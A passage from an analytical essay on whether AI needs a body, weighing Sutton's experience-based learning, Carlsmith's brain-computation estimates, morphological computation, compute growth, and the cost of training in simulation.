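Brooks criticised the Bitter Lesson in 2019, but Sutton shares his dislike of ready-made world models. In *The Increasing Role of Sensorimotor Experience in AI*, slides for a talk, Sutton contrasts two ways a system can represent its situation. One uses statements about outside objects, such as "block C is on block A". The other is a summary of past sensations and actions that helps to predict and control future ones. Sutton prefers the summary and calls experience "the agent's only access to the world". He thinks AI has moved towards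 experience because experience makes systems easier to ground, train and scale.

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) predict that future agents will learn mainly from what happens when they act, over months or years, rather than from human examples. They also want rewards to come from results. For example, the reward for a cake recipe would depend on how the baked cake tastes, rather than on the opinion of an expert who has only read the recipe. A system trained on the expert's opinion will not discover a good recipe that the expert underrates.

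None of this requires a physical body. Sutton says in the 2026 podcast that a machine that learns from experience could be a robot but "also could live entirely on the internet", where it might learn to route data more efficiently. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni made a similar point against Brooks in the 1990s. His *Intelligence without Robots* argues that robots are neither necessary nor sufficient as a basis for AI research, and that operating systems and databases are also real environments for studying agents. Experiments in these environments need less money, effort and expertise than experiments with robots.

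### The body as a means of experiment

The commenter under the LessWrong review gives a more specific reason for a body. An AI could learn about a child's blocks by watching thousands of hours of video, or by controlling a robot with hands and being rewarded for putting the blocks into states it hadn't seen. The commenter thinks the robot would learn cause and effect better, because it can compare what happens when it moves a block with what happens when it acts differently or does nothing, while everything else stays the same.

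To see what can go wrong with video, suppose a system watches 200 towers, half with a heavy block on top and half with a light one.

| Builder | Heavy block on top | Light block on top |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 16 of 80 fall (20%) | 2 of 20 fall (10%) |
| Toddler | 14 of 20 fall (70%) | 48 of 80 fall (60%) |
| All towers | 30 of 100 fall (30%) | 50 of 100 fall (50%) |

A heavy block on top makes a tower ten percentage points more likely to fall for either kind of builder. Towers with heavy tops still fall less often in the totals, because adults build more carefully and also put heavy blocks on top more often. A system could correct for this if it recorded who built each tower, but it would first have to identify the builder as a possible factor. A robot that repeatedly builds the same tower and changes only the top block gets the right answer without identifying that factor.

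Silver and Sutton apply similar reasoning to all human knowledge. A system trained to imitate how people reasoned 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained on the experts of 300 years ago would have used Newton's physics. People moved beyond these ideas by testing them against the world. Silver and Sutton fear that an AI that cannot do the same will become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

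These arguments support giving an AI the ability to intervene, which can take many forms. A software agent runs a controlled experiment when it changes one line of a program and reruns the tests. Silver and Sutton imagine agents that study the physical world by remotely operating a telescope or a laboratory's robotic arm. The commenter accepts an accurate simulation in place of a robot and says the system doesn't need to be connected to a robot while it learns. If records of a robot's experiments are enough, an AI can learn from them without its own body.

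The methods Sutton favors make faster progress with more compute, but physical experiments take time that compute can't shorten. A block takes just as long to fall however fast the computer is. Silver and Sutton acknowledge this limit and give the example of drug trials, which can't be finished overnight. Learning from a body is compatible with the Bitter Lesson, but it may therefore benefit less from cheaper compute than learning from games or text does.

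Sutton and his co-founder, Khurram Javed, distrust hand-written simulators, even though simulation is the obvious way to turn compute into experience. Sutton calls any simulation of the world "microscopic" compared with the world itself. When the hosts replied that some self-driving car companies had trained mostly in simulation, Javed answered that engineers must have kept correcting the simulator whenever it failed to match real roads. He would rather have agents learn their own simulators from experience. By Sutton's standards, a body in a hand-built simulator is worse than a real one in this respect, because the designers have to write the physics.

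### Copying the human form

A human-like hand works a little like an inductive bias, though it isn't knowledge built into a program. It makes some grips easy to learn and others impossible, and it does not improve with more compute. Someone who chooses it only because people have hands comes close to the mistake Sutton describes of assuming that a system should work the way its designers do.

Sutton calls animal learning a source of inspiration for AI, but not a constraint. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that understanding a squirrel would take researchers almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. If he is right, little of what matters is specific to the human body. Patel thought researchers should pay more attention to what sets people apart, since no other animal makes semiconductors. He pointed to cultural knowledge, such as the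 many steps of hunting a seal in the Arctic, which he said nobody could work out alone and each generation has to learn by imitation.

A roughly human shape might make it easier for a robot to learn by imitating people, but the robot would still have to practise. Javed notes that even people cannot simply copy each other's movements. If he moved his mouth, tongue and vocal cords exactly as Sutton does to pronounce "Paris", a different sound would come out, so he has to find the right movements himself. Designers may still want human-like robots for practical reasons, such as using tools made for people, and the Bitter Lesson is no objection to that.

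### Do language models follow the lesson?

Patel told Sutton that many people use the Bitter Lesson to justify scaling up language models. Sutton was less sure the models are an example of it. He agreed that they use massive computation, but said they are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He expects them to run out of human data and lose to systems that learn from experience. In 2026 he called language models both a positive and a negative example of the lesson.

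Sutton seems to have changed his position on human data. His 2019 essay praised speech recognition systems that learned from "huge training sets", which also came from people. If human data counts as built-in human knowledge, those systems were less clear victories for general methods. Sutton now sounds more like Brooks, who complained that large datasets merely move the human work somewhere else. But nobody writes what the text says into a language model as rules, so by the 2019 essay's standard, training on text is a general method, though its supply of data is limited.

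Patel defended the models as a starting point. In his view, training on text lets a model make reasonable first guesses, so it gets some answers right, and trial and error can build on those successes. He accepted that most future compute will probably go into learning from experience, and asked why that learning could not begin with a language model.

Sutton replied that language models predict what a person would say rather than what will happen in the world. He said they have no goal that makes one answer better than another, and that they don't change when something unexpected happens. He conceded that starting from human knowledge need not be a mistake, but said it had always turned out badly in practice because researchers become locked into that approach.

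Sutton's point about goals is weaker for models also trained with rewards, since producing a valid proof is a definite goal. His point about surprise is stronger, because most models' weights stay fixed while people use them. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, a LessWrong discussion of the interview, includes the reply that a whole system can keep learning, perhaps by saving notes, even if the language model inside it does not.

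Sutton's historical point fits Go, where AlphaGo Zero became stronger than AlphaGo without human games. But a Go program can learn from the start because even random moves finish games and sometimes win them. A program that types random characters will almost never produce a valid proof, so it needs another source of early successes, such as human text. Sutton told Patel that the Bitter Lesson is an observation about 70 years of history and need not apply to the next 70.

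### Trial and error on computers

Recent systems suggest that Patel is right about the starting point and Sutton about the value of experience. One of Silver and Sutton's main examples is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that in 2024 became the first to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated another 100 million by working with software that checks each step.

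Language models have since followed a similar path. Silver and Sutton cite a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. It first trained on a large amount of text, then learned to solve problems from rewards for correct results, without human demonstrations of each solution. Patel mentions a model that reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad later that year. Models can also keep learning after release. According to Javed, the coding tool Cursor updates some of its models with data from its users, but in large batches, because updating a model on one example at a time tends to destroy what it has already learned.

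All these systems improved through trial and error without a physical body. Sutton answers that mathematics is a special case, because the consequences of a mathematical step can be calculated, whereas a system has to learn the consequences of an action in the physical world. The same is largely true of software, where running a program shows at once what it does. Silver and Sutton also concede that earlier systems mastered many simulated games but did not progress to open-ended real problems, where it is less clear what counts as success.

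The results therefore count against the idea that learning by experiment always needs a physical body. They are much weaker evidence about tasks with blocks or in kitchens, where no proof checker can verify a system's answers and the system has to get its information from a simulator, people's records or sensors in the world.

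## How much computation could the body add to the brain's?

If the body's role in thinking is extra computation, a machine needs enough computing power to match both the brain (B) and whatever the rest of the body does for thinking (E). The total, B + E, is 1 + E/B times what the brain alone would require. The LessWrong reviewer suggested that this factor might be 2, 10 or 100, but did not estimate E.

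### Carlsmith's estimate for the brain

Even B is very uncertain. Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) gives the full reasoning behind his figure of 10^15 FLOP/s. He consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods.

He gives most weight to the mechanistic method, which adds up the cost of modelling the signals between brain cells. A neuron that fires sends an electrical pulse, called a spike, to other neurons through connections called synapses. The sum goes as follows:

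- **Spikes.** The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and Carlsmith thinks each receives between 0.1 and 1 spikes a second. That makes 10^13 to 10^15 arrivals a second. At 1 to 100 FLOPs each, they cost 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.
- **Firing.** Each of about 10^11 neurons also has to "decide" when to fire. Models of this decision cost between 100 and 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron, which again gives 10^13 to 10^17 for the brain.
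- **Learning.** Several models of how synapses change with experience fit within the same range.
- **Other signals.** Carlsmith guesses that chemicals that spread between cells, for example, add little to the total, because they act slowly and imprecisely.

The functional method starts from a brain region whose task computers can already do. An image classifier of the time used about 10^9 FLOPs per picture, and people can recognise about ten pictures a second, so matching that rate takes 10^10 FLOP/s. Carlsmith's middle case makes two assumptions that he calls "very made-up". It assumes that human-level recognition would need 100 times as much computation, and that this recognition uses 1% of the visual cortex. Scaling up to the whole brain then gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s.

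The limit method uses physics to look for an upper bound on the computing power needed to match the brain. Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, so the brain's 20 watts could power at most about 7 × 10^21 erasures a second. If every FLOP that a computer needs corresponds to at least one erasure in the brain, the computer needs at most about 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Carlsmith finds this plausible but not conclusive.

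The communication method compares how fast brains and computers move information. One comparison suggests 10^14 FLOP/s or less, and another suggests 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith had not checked either closely.

After weighing all four, he judged that 10^15 FLOP/s is probably enough, and put the chance that a machine needs more than 10^21 FLOP/s at under 10%. He stresses that these are rough calculations by someone trained in philosophy, and that neuroscientists have no consensus. They also estimate how much computation would be enough, not the minimum, since a more efficient design than the brain's might need less.

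The estimate could also be much too low. If a model has to update every synapse each millisecond, instead of only when a spike arrives, it requires at least 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s. One team needed a seven-layer neural network to predict the output of a single, very detailed model neuron. At that rate, the whole brain would need about 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s. When Carlsmith wrote, nobody had simulated a worm with 302 neurons well enough to match the real animal's behavior in a wide range of situations, although researchers had mapped its connections by 1986.

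All these figures leave out the body. For tasks that need a body or rely on processing outside the brain, Carlsmith counts only the brain's share. In an endnote to the work, which the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned and published, he says he has not studied the literature on embodiment in depth and that many of its claims may be true. He rejects only the claim that a system without a body could not, even in principle, solve software problems, compete in mathematics contests or review scientific papers.

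### Estimates since 2020

Later work has not narrowed the range much, and some of it builds on Carlsmith's estimate. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts his 10^15. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, starts from the same number but raises it to about 3 × 10^16 because the brain is so efficient, and allows for a hundredfold error in either direction. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10^16 as a convenient unit, drawn from published estimates of 10^15 to 10^17, and adds that the question has "no canonical answer".

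Higher figures come from work on a particular computer design or on a more faithful copy of the brain. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) proposes a brain-like computer design and calculates that a brain modelled this way performs between 8.6 × 10^16 and 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025), which considers how to copy a brain rather than only match its abilities, calls the hardware needs "radically uncertain" and cites a range from 10^15 to 10^30, depending on how much biological detail the copy must include.

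This wide spread matters less for the body than it might seem, because the factor is a ratio. If neurons take a thousand times more computation to model than Carlsmith thought, the same is probably true of neurons in the spinal cord, so E rises along with B.

### Nerve cells outside the brain

One commenter on the review said it was false that the body adds computing power. They argued that the brain contains everything that drives movement, apart from certain primitive reflexes, and that most of the brain is idle during any one task. In their view, then, people who move their hands while doing geometry aren't doing it because their brains lack capacity. The commenter thought it reasonable to multiply the brain's computation by about 1 to account for the body. The reviewer agreed with the intuition and considered a factor of 100 "vanishingly unlikely", but kept it as a generous upper bound.

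Networks of neurons outside the brain do some processing of their own. A cat with a severed spinal cord can still make stepping movements on a treadmill, and the gut can push food along without instructions from the brain. Counting the neurons in these networks gives a first estimate of how much processing they do.

| Where | Neurons | Compared with the brain's 86 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Spinal cord | About 200 million | 0.2% |
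| Gut | 100 to 600 million | 0.1% to 0.7% |
| Light-sensitive cells in both eyes | About 200 million | 0.2% |
| Total | 0.5 to 1 billion | 0.6% to 1.2% |

If neurons outside the brain each do about as much computing as neurons inside it, the brain and body together do roughly 1.01 times as much as the brain alone. For the total to be twice the brain's, each neuron outside the brain would have to do between 86 and 172 times as much as one inside it. For the total to be 100 times the brain's, each would have to do at least 8,500 times as much.

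Neuron counts are a crude measure of computation. About 80% of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, which mainly helps coordinate movement, and only about 16 billion are in the cerebral cortex, which does most of what people call thinking. Even compared with the cortex alone, a billion extra neurons in the body would add only about 6% to the count.

The retina allows a second check because researchers have tried to estimate its computing directly. The roboticist Hans Moravec put it at 10^9 calculations a second, assuming that the retina detects edges and motion. Carlsmith points out that it does more, such as anticipating where a moving object will be. Neural networks that predict the retina's output suggest 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, though he is very unsure of these figures. Using the highest figure for each eye and his 10^15 for the brain, the eyes add 20%. This comparison is biased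 towards overstating what the eyes add, since it uses a more compute-intensive kind of model for the eye than for the brain. The brain is between a thousand and a million times larger than a retina by mass, volume, energy use and similar measures, so each eye should add 0.1% at most.

The computation that hormones add is harder to estimate. In 2002 the philosopher Paul Thagard estimated about 10^23 calculations a second by treating every protein in the brain as a small processor and supposing that a neuron might influence a million others through hormones. But a chemical can have a large effect on thought without doing much computing. The level of adrenaline in the blood is a single number that changes over seconds or minutes, and a program could track it and let it influence every decision with very little computation.

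### Fingers, paper and memory

Another commenter asked what counts as using things outside the brain. Working through a problem in writing clearly does, but it's not obvious whether wiggling one's fingers without a pen does too.

The commenter who had argued for a factor of 1 answered by comparing amounts of storage. If each of 86 billion neurons has 1,000 synapses, and each synapse holds 4 bytes, the brain stores

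86 × 10^9 × 1,000 × 4 = 3.44 × 10^14 bytes, or 344 terabytes.

The 4 bytes are a guess, but the total is reasonable. Carlsmith cites a measurement suggesting that a synapse holds at least 4.7 bits, which gives 59 to 590 terabytes across his range of synapse counts. Ten fingers, each either up or down, hold ten bits, and a page of notes holds perhaps 3,000 characters, or 3 kilobytes. The brain's storage therefore equals more than 100 billion pages of notes.

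Paper adds almost nothing to the amount a person can store, but that amount is a poor measure of paper's value. People can keep only a few items in mind at once. To multiply 7,386 by 4,925 on paper, someone writes down four intermediate results and then adds them. The notes come to fewer than 30 digits, yet most people could not do the multiplication without them. The brain's synapses have room for 30 digits, but the brain cannot store them instantly and recall them without error.

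In the theory of computation, external storage also lets a limited processor continue a calculation it would otherwise have to abandon, even though the storage performs no operations itself. In 1936 Alan Turing modelled a person calculating with pencil and paper as a simple device that reads and writes symbols on a tape. With an unlimited tape, such a device can carry out any calculation that any computer can. Without the tape, it cannot even check whether the brackets match in an arbitrarily long formula, because it can keep count of only a limited number of open brackets.

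Paper helps people think a great deal, even though it adds zero FLOP/s. This supports the embodied theorists' view that some thinking takes place outside the head, but not the claim that a machine needs a body, because computers already have fast, exact and cheap memory. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory can hold about five million pages of notes, and language models work through long problems by writing out intermediate steps and reading them back.

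### Work done by shape and material

Muscles, bones and skin have no neurons of their own, but they may reduce how much the brain has to calculate. Roboticists use the term "morphological computation" when a body's shape and material do work that would otherwise require calculation by a controller.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam once remarked that people could be made of Swiss cheese and it wouldn't matter, because the mind depends on how its parts are organised. *Computing with bodies for Brain theory* (2013) replies that discovering this "actually would matter for the science of mind". That may well be right about explaining people, but how much computation a machine would need to replace the body's material is a separate question. Some of the best-known examples allow rough answers.

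**Walking without a brain.** In 1990 the engineer Tad McGeer described legged machines that walk down a gentle slope with no motor, sensor or computer. Each leg swings forward like a pendulum, and the slope supplies the energy. The gait also corrects itself, which McGeer explained using a simpler object, a wheel with spokes but no rim that rolls downhill by tipping from one spoke to the next.

Let K be the wheel's energy of motion just after a spoke lands, and G the energy it gains from the slope before the next one lands. The impact preserves only a fraction r of the energy, so after the next landing the wheel has

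K′ = r(K + G).

The wheel keeps a steady pace when K′ equals K, which happens at K* = rG/(1 − r). Subtracting one equation from the other gives

K′ − K* = r(K − K*).

Each step therefore multiplies any departure from the steady pace by r. For a wheel with 12 spokes and all its weight at the hub, r is 0.75, so only about 6% of the extra energy from a push is left after ten steps.

A computer could make the same correction with a handful of FLOPs per step, by measuring the energy, subtracting the target and multiplying by a constant. Real walking is harder, but its controllers still use little computation compared with the brain. A neural network with a million weights that chose a robot's movements 50 times a second would use 10^8 FLOP/s, at two FLOPs per weight. That is a ten-millionth of Carlsmith's figure for the brain.

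The bigger saving is in energy. In 2005 Steve Collins, Andy Ruina and colleagues described a motorised robot, based on passive walkers, that used about as much energy per unit of weight and distance as a person walking. They estimated that Honda's humanoid robot Asimo, which controlled its joints much more tightly, used more than ten times as much. Extra FLOP/s would not substitute for legs that save this energy.

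**Hearing.** The inner ear comes closer to real calculation, because it separates a sound into its frequencies before any neuron fires. Sound makes a membrane vibrate, and different places along it respond most strongly to different pitches. About 3,500 sensory cells then send the result to the brain. A computer could imitate this with 3,500 filters, each processing 40,000 sound samples a second at perhaps 10 FLOPs per sample. This would take 1.4 × 10^9 FLOP/s for each ear, or about three millionths of 10^15 FLOP/s for both.

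**Soft bodies as computers.** The philosopher Vincent Müller and the roboticist Matej Hoffmann argue that most examples of morphological computation are not computation. In their view, the legs of a passive walker make control easier, but nobody uses them to compute anything. Soft bodies can meet this stricter standard.

In 2015 Kohei Nakajima and colleagues hung a silicone arm, modelled on an octopus's, in a tank of water. A motor turned the base of the arm according to a stream of input numbers, and ten sensors measured how the arm bent. Because the arm keeps moving for a while after each turn, its shape at any moment depends on a complicated combination of several recent inputs. The researchers computed an output as a weighted sum of the sensor readings, and trained only the weights. Because the arm supplied the memory and the complicated mixing, the system learned tasks that require memory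 of earlier inputs, which a weighted sum of the current input could not do by itself.

Many physical things can contribute to a computation. In 2003 Chrisantha Fernando and Sampsa Sojakka used ripples in a bucket of water to help tell the spoken word "zero" from "one". The ripples were useful only because a program read them and turned them into an answer. A human body could help in a similar way if the brain learned to read the stretch of the body's muscles and skin.

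These experiments involve little computation. A simulated network of 100 fully connected units would be more than enough to replace an arm with ten sensors. It needs about 20,000 FLOPs per update, or 10^6 FLOP/s at 50 updates a second. A thousand such arms would add a millionth of the brain's 10^15 FLOP/s.

In 2013, Keyan Zahedi and Nihat Ay proposed an information-theoretic measure of the body's contribution to movement. Let W be the current state of the body and its surroundings, W′ their state a moment later, and A the controller's action. The measure is how much W reveals about W′ to someone who already knows A. It is zero if the controller dictates every detail of the movement and high if the body largely determines what happens next. But a stone rolling down a hill also scores highly, because its motion depends on its own state rather than a controller. The measure detects the influence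 of physics whether or not that influence is useful, and it does not translate into FLOP/s.

In 2014, Daniel Haeufle and colleagues came closer to measuring a saving by calculating how much sensor information the controllers needed in two computer models of hopping. A leg with an electric motor and a standard controller needed 660 bits, whereas a leg with a realistic muscle and a simple reflex needed 32, because the muscle's natural springiness helped control the hopping.

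That is a factor of about 20, well within the reviewer's range of 2 to 100. However, it applies to controlling a hop, and 660 bits is only enough to store about 80 characters of text. Even if a body makes one physical task 20 times easier to control, it doesn't follow that a machine would need 20 times the brain's computing power to reason about geometry.

### Simulating a body and matching what it does

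The estimates above ask what it would take to match the body's results. Simulating its physics can cost vastly more.

The computation needed to simulate a body can be made arbitrarily large by simulating it in finer detail. Suppose a program divides a 70-litre body into 70 million cubes, each one millimetre wide, and must update each cube 10,000 times a second, using 1,000 FLOPs per update. The simulation then needs 7 × 10^14 FLOP/s, almost as much as Carlsmith's figure for the brain. Cubes a tenth as wide are 1,000 times as numerous and may need updating ten times as often, so the simulation would need 7 × 10^18 FLOP/s, or 7,000 times Carlsmith's figure.

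This does not mean that the body performs 7 × 10^18 useful operations a second. Carlsmith makes a similar point about complicated models of neurons, noting that a hurricane can't be used as a supercomputer even though it takes a supercomputer to predict one. He also describes a group of about 30 neurons in the stomach of crabs and their relatives that drives rhythmic muscle movements. Good models of these cells, at about 10^6 FLOP/s each, would need 3 × 10^7 FLOP/s in total, but he suspects that a program could produce the rhythm directly, without modeling any neurons.

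The higher figure would be right if thinking depended on the body's exact physical behaviour and no simpler substitute would work. The clearest physical examples suggest that one would. Walking, hearing and hopping rely on a few regularities in how the body behaves, and a controller or filter can reproduce those without simulating every cubic millimetre of tissue. Simulation is also useful for giving a learning system something to practise on, but that computation counts as part of training.

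### How long the extra factor would take to make up

The reviewer's last step is that a factor of 100 stops mattering as compute grows. If compute grows by a factor g each year, making up a factor f takes

t = log f / log g years.

Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026), found that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, it doubles in nine months, grows tenfold in two and a half years, and grows a hundredfold in five years. Other ways of measuring growth give different times.

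| What is growing | Growth per year | Factor of 2 | Factor of 10 | Factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5-fold | 9 months | 2.5 years | 5 years |
| All AI computing capacity since 2022 | 3.3-fold | 7 months | 1.9 years | 3.9 years |
| Capacity to run AI agents, latest year | 4.6-fold | 5 months | 1.5 years | 3 years |
| Moore's law alone | 1.4-fold | 2 years | 6.6 years | 13 years |

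The second row uses the rate from Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. The third uses the rate from Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, which found that the capacity to run agents grew much faster than raw computing power. Li's rate may be the most relevant for running a finished system, but a single year is little to extrapolate from.

These rates may not last. Epoch AI reports that chip sales grew about sixfold in 2023 and sees signs of a further slowdown since 2024, though these are not statistically significant and may reflect a pause between chip generations. The faster rates also include growth in spending, so for someone with a fixed budget, the 13 years in the Moore's law row is a better guide.

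A single system may not have to wait for faster hardware, though, since Fugaku could already supply a hundred times Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s in 2020. Memory would be a greater constraint. Carlsmith calculates that storing one byte for every synapse would take roughly 3,000 to 30,000 of the V100 chips available when he wrote. At 10^14 FLOP/s each, even 3,000 would supply 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, three times what the factor of 100 requires, so a system with enough of these chips for the memory would also have enough computing power.

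A factor of 100 is also small compared with the uncertainty about the brain. Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s spans a factor of 10,000, or ten years of growth at 2.5-fold a year. If the brain needs only 10^13 FLOP/s, a body that multiplied this by 100 would bring the total to his central estimate of 10^15. The neuron counts suggest a factor nearer 1.01, equivalent to four days of growth at the same rate.

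## What would bodily experience cost in training?

If a body matters because of the experience it provides, most of the computation it requires is for training. A robot may need thousands of attempts to learn to stack blocks, each requiring computation, but once it has learned, stacking one more takes little. Carlsmith mentions an image classifier that uses about 10^10 FLOPs to label a picture but took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as many.

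The LessWrong reviewer applied the factor of 100 only to the compute needed to run a system. How the factor affects training depends on how much experience the system needs and where that experience comes from.

### A lifetime of experience

A human life gives a first estimate. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so at Carlsmith's central figure for the brain, a person's brain performs

10^15 × 10^9 = 10^24 FLOPs

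between birth and the age of 30. This covers everything the brain does with its bodily experience, from the first attempts to grasp a rattle. If the body multiplied the computation by 100, the total would be 10^26.

AI companies already use more compute than that to train single models. xAI's Grok-3 was the first to pass 10^26 FLOPs, in February 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025).

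| | FLOPs |
|---|---|
| A brain for 30 years | 10^24 |
| The same with a factor of 100 for the body | 10^26 |
| Grok 4 (xAI, 2025) | 5 × 10^26 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, 2026) | 9.4 × 10^26 |

The figure for Grok 4 comes from Epoch AI. The figure for GPT-6 Astra, the highest in Epoch AI's data, comes from a December 2026 note by Our World in Data. It equals 940 lifetimes of brain activity, or about nine after dividing by the factor of 100.

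These figures are rough. About half of the notable models in the data have no estimate, including many of the newest. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* explains that the estimates may be off by a factor of 3 in either direction when developers publish the details, and by a factor of 31 when Epoch AI guesses from similar models. Some leading models also use less compute. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, discusses a statement by Anthropic that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took no more than 10^26 FLOPs to train.

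The lifetime sum assumes that a machine learns as efficiently as a child, which Cotra (2020) doubted in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. Her report for Open Philanthropy estimated the compute needed to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would greatly speed up economic growth, using a human lifetime as one of six starting points. She noted that OpenAI's GPT-3 had learned from text that would take a person about 100 lifetimes to read, and that AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II, had practised for about 10,000 lifetimes. Babies may also inherit some core knowledge from evolution.

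Cotra therefore multiplied the lifetime sum by 1,000 to get a median of 10^27 FLOPs, almost exactly what GPT-6 Astra used. Even then, she gave only a 5% chance that a human lifetime was the right starting point. GPT-6 Astra shows that a company can afford this much computation, but not that it would be enough for a model to learn what people learn through their bodies.

### When a factor of 100 becomes 10,000

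A model that needs 100 times as much compute to run may need far more than 100 times as much to train. For a typical language model, training compute is roughly

C = 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. When the network processes a token, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the weights costs about four more FLOPs for each.

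A model with 100 times as many weights takes 100 times as much compute to run. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that developers get the most from a given amount of training compute if they increase the weights and the data in about equal proportion. With 100 times the data as well, training takes 100 × 100 = 10,000 times as much compute. Cotra assumed that data needs grow slightly more slowly than the number of weights, N, in proportion to N^0.8, so training compute would grow by a factor of 100^1.8, or about 4,000.

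Multiplying the lifetime sum by 10,000 gives 10^28 FLOPs, about 11 times the figure for GPT-6 Astra. The compute used to train notable models has grown 4.3-fold a year, and at that rate developers could reach 10^28 FLOPs in less than two years. If the machine also needs 100 times as much experience as a person, as GPT-3 did, the total is 10^30 FLOPs and the wait is nearly five years. These delays are significant, but short compared with the decades people have spent arguing about embodiment.

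Squaring the body's factor matters only if the factor is large. If it is nearer 1.01, as the neuron counts suggest, training takes about 2% more compute.

The rule also depends on the extra computation being done by extra weights that have to be learned. Much of what a body contributes doesn't require such weights. For example, a programmer could write the inner ear's filters directly. A model can also use the same weights several times, for instance by writing out more intermediate steps before it answers, which increases the compute needed to run it but not the number of weights.

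As an extreme case, Cotra pointed to the human genome, which holds about 750 megabytes of information yet specifies a brain that performs perhaps 10^15 FLOP/s. If designers could describe a model just as compactly, the data it needs might depend on the size of that description, but she doubted that they could do so soon. The rule can also fail in the other direction. Some models use only a fraction of their weights on each input, so their running compute understates their size.

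Learning by doing also takes more compute when the result of each attempt takes longer to appear. Cotra multiplies the number of attempts a learner needs by the "effective horizon", roughly the amount of experience needed to tell whether an attempt has worked. A robot can detect within a second whether it has caught a ball, but it may need a day to detect whether it has stored food properly. For the same number of attempts, the second skill takes 86,400 times as much experience. Cotra's median estimates of the compute needed to train a large neural network ranged from about 10^31 to 10^38 FLOPs, depending mainly on this horizon.

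For work on computers, the higher figures now look much too pessimistic. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review by the blogger Scott Alexander, notes that AI systems were about to manage tasks that take people a day. Those systems were trained with far less than 10^31 FLOPs, but they had text to learn from and often software that could check their work in seconds.

### How a simulated body works

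A child learns in a physical world that already exists, so the lifetime sum includes nothing for providing one. A machine can instead practise in a simulator, which calculates what a body would do and sense.

A physics simulator stores the position and speed of every part of the body and every nearby object. It moves time forward in small steps, usually a few thousandths of a second each. In each step it adds up the forces from gravity and the motors, finds objects that touch, works out the forces between them, and updates the positions and speeds. The learner receives the new sensor readings and chooses its next movement.

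Contact is the hardest part to simulate. An object in free flight moves smoothly, but its speed changes almost instantly when it hits a table. A ball falling at 5 metres a second travels 5 centimetres in a hundredth of a second, so if the program checks for contact only that often, the ball could pass through a thin board between checks. With steps of a thousandth of a second, the ball moves only 5 millimetres per step, but the program has to calculate ten times as many steps. Contacts also affect one another. The force under the bottom block in a stack depends on every block above it, so the program has to solve for all the forces together.

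If the learner uses a camera, the simulator must also draw what the camera would see. Suppose each image has 300,000 pixels, each pixel takes 1,000 FLOPs to draw, and the camera records 30 images a second. Drawing the images would then take about 10^10 FLOP/s. Realistic shadows and reflections can require much more computation.

Simulating a simple body takes little compute. In 2018 OpenAI trained a robot hand to turn a block to any requested position, using 6,144 processor cores to run the simulations. The cores generated about 100 years of experience in 50 hours, so each ran nearly three times as fast as real time. If every core performed 10^11 FLOP/s, a high estimate, each simulated second took at most about 3.5 × 10^10 FLOPs.

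Graphics chips have since made this kind of practice much faster, because one chip can simulate thousands of robots at once. In 2021, Nikita Rudin and colleagues used a single chip to train a four-legged robot to walk on flat ground in under four minutes and on uneven ground in 20 minutes. MuJoCo Playground, a free toolkit from 2025, can train controllers for humanoids and robot hands in minutes.

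### The cost of a whole world

Thirty years of human experience include much more than one block. *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report* (Sempere, 2022) gives two rough reference points for simulating larger worlds. The recommended hardware for the video game Minecraft performs about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s, and a supercomputer built for weather and climate forecasting performs 6 × 10^16. The table multiplies these rates by 10^9 seconds, about thirty years, and adds the simulation of a body in one-millimetre cubes from the estimate of running compute.

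| What the computer simulates | FLOP/s | FLOPs for 30 years | Compared with the brain's 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A robot hand and a block | At most 3.5 × 10^10 | 3.5 × 10^19 | 0.004% |
| Minecraft | 5 × 10^11 | 5 × 10^20 | 0.05% |
| A body in one-millimetre cubes | 7 × 10^14 | 7 × 10^23 | 70% |
| The Earth's atmosphere | 6 × 10^16 | 6 × 10^25 | 60 times |

Simulating the world could therefore take almost no compute compared with training the learner, or far more. A child doesn't need an accurate simulation of the atmosphere to learn about blocks, which favours the lower estimate. But Minecraft would be a poor place to learn how objects support each other, because most of its large cubes stay in the air when a player removes the ones below. Nobody knows how detailed a simulated world has to be to teach what ordinary life teaches.

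The simulator uses compute on top of what the learner uses. If the learner becomes 100 times larger but needs the same amount of practice, the amount of compute the simulator uses stays the same.

### Why simulated skills fail on real machines

A simulator is only useful if what the robot learns there also works outside it. Small errors in the physics can be enough to prevent this. A block that starts at speed v slides a distance of

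d = v² / (2μg),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and μ measures the friction. At 1 metre a second, the block slides 10.2 centimetres if μ is 0.5 and 12.7 centimetres if it is 0.4. A robot that has practised with the first value will push a real block with the second value 25% too far. Real motors also respond late, joints wear, cameras shift, and soft things such as cloth bend in ways that are expensive to calculate.

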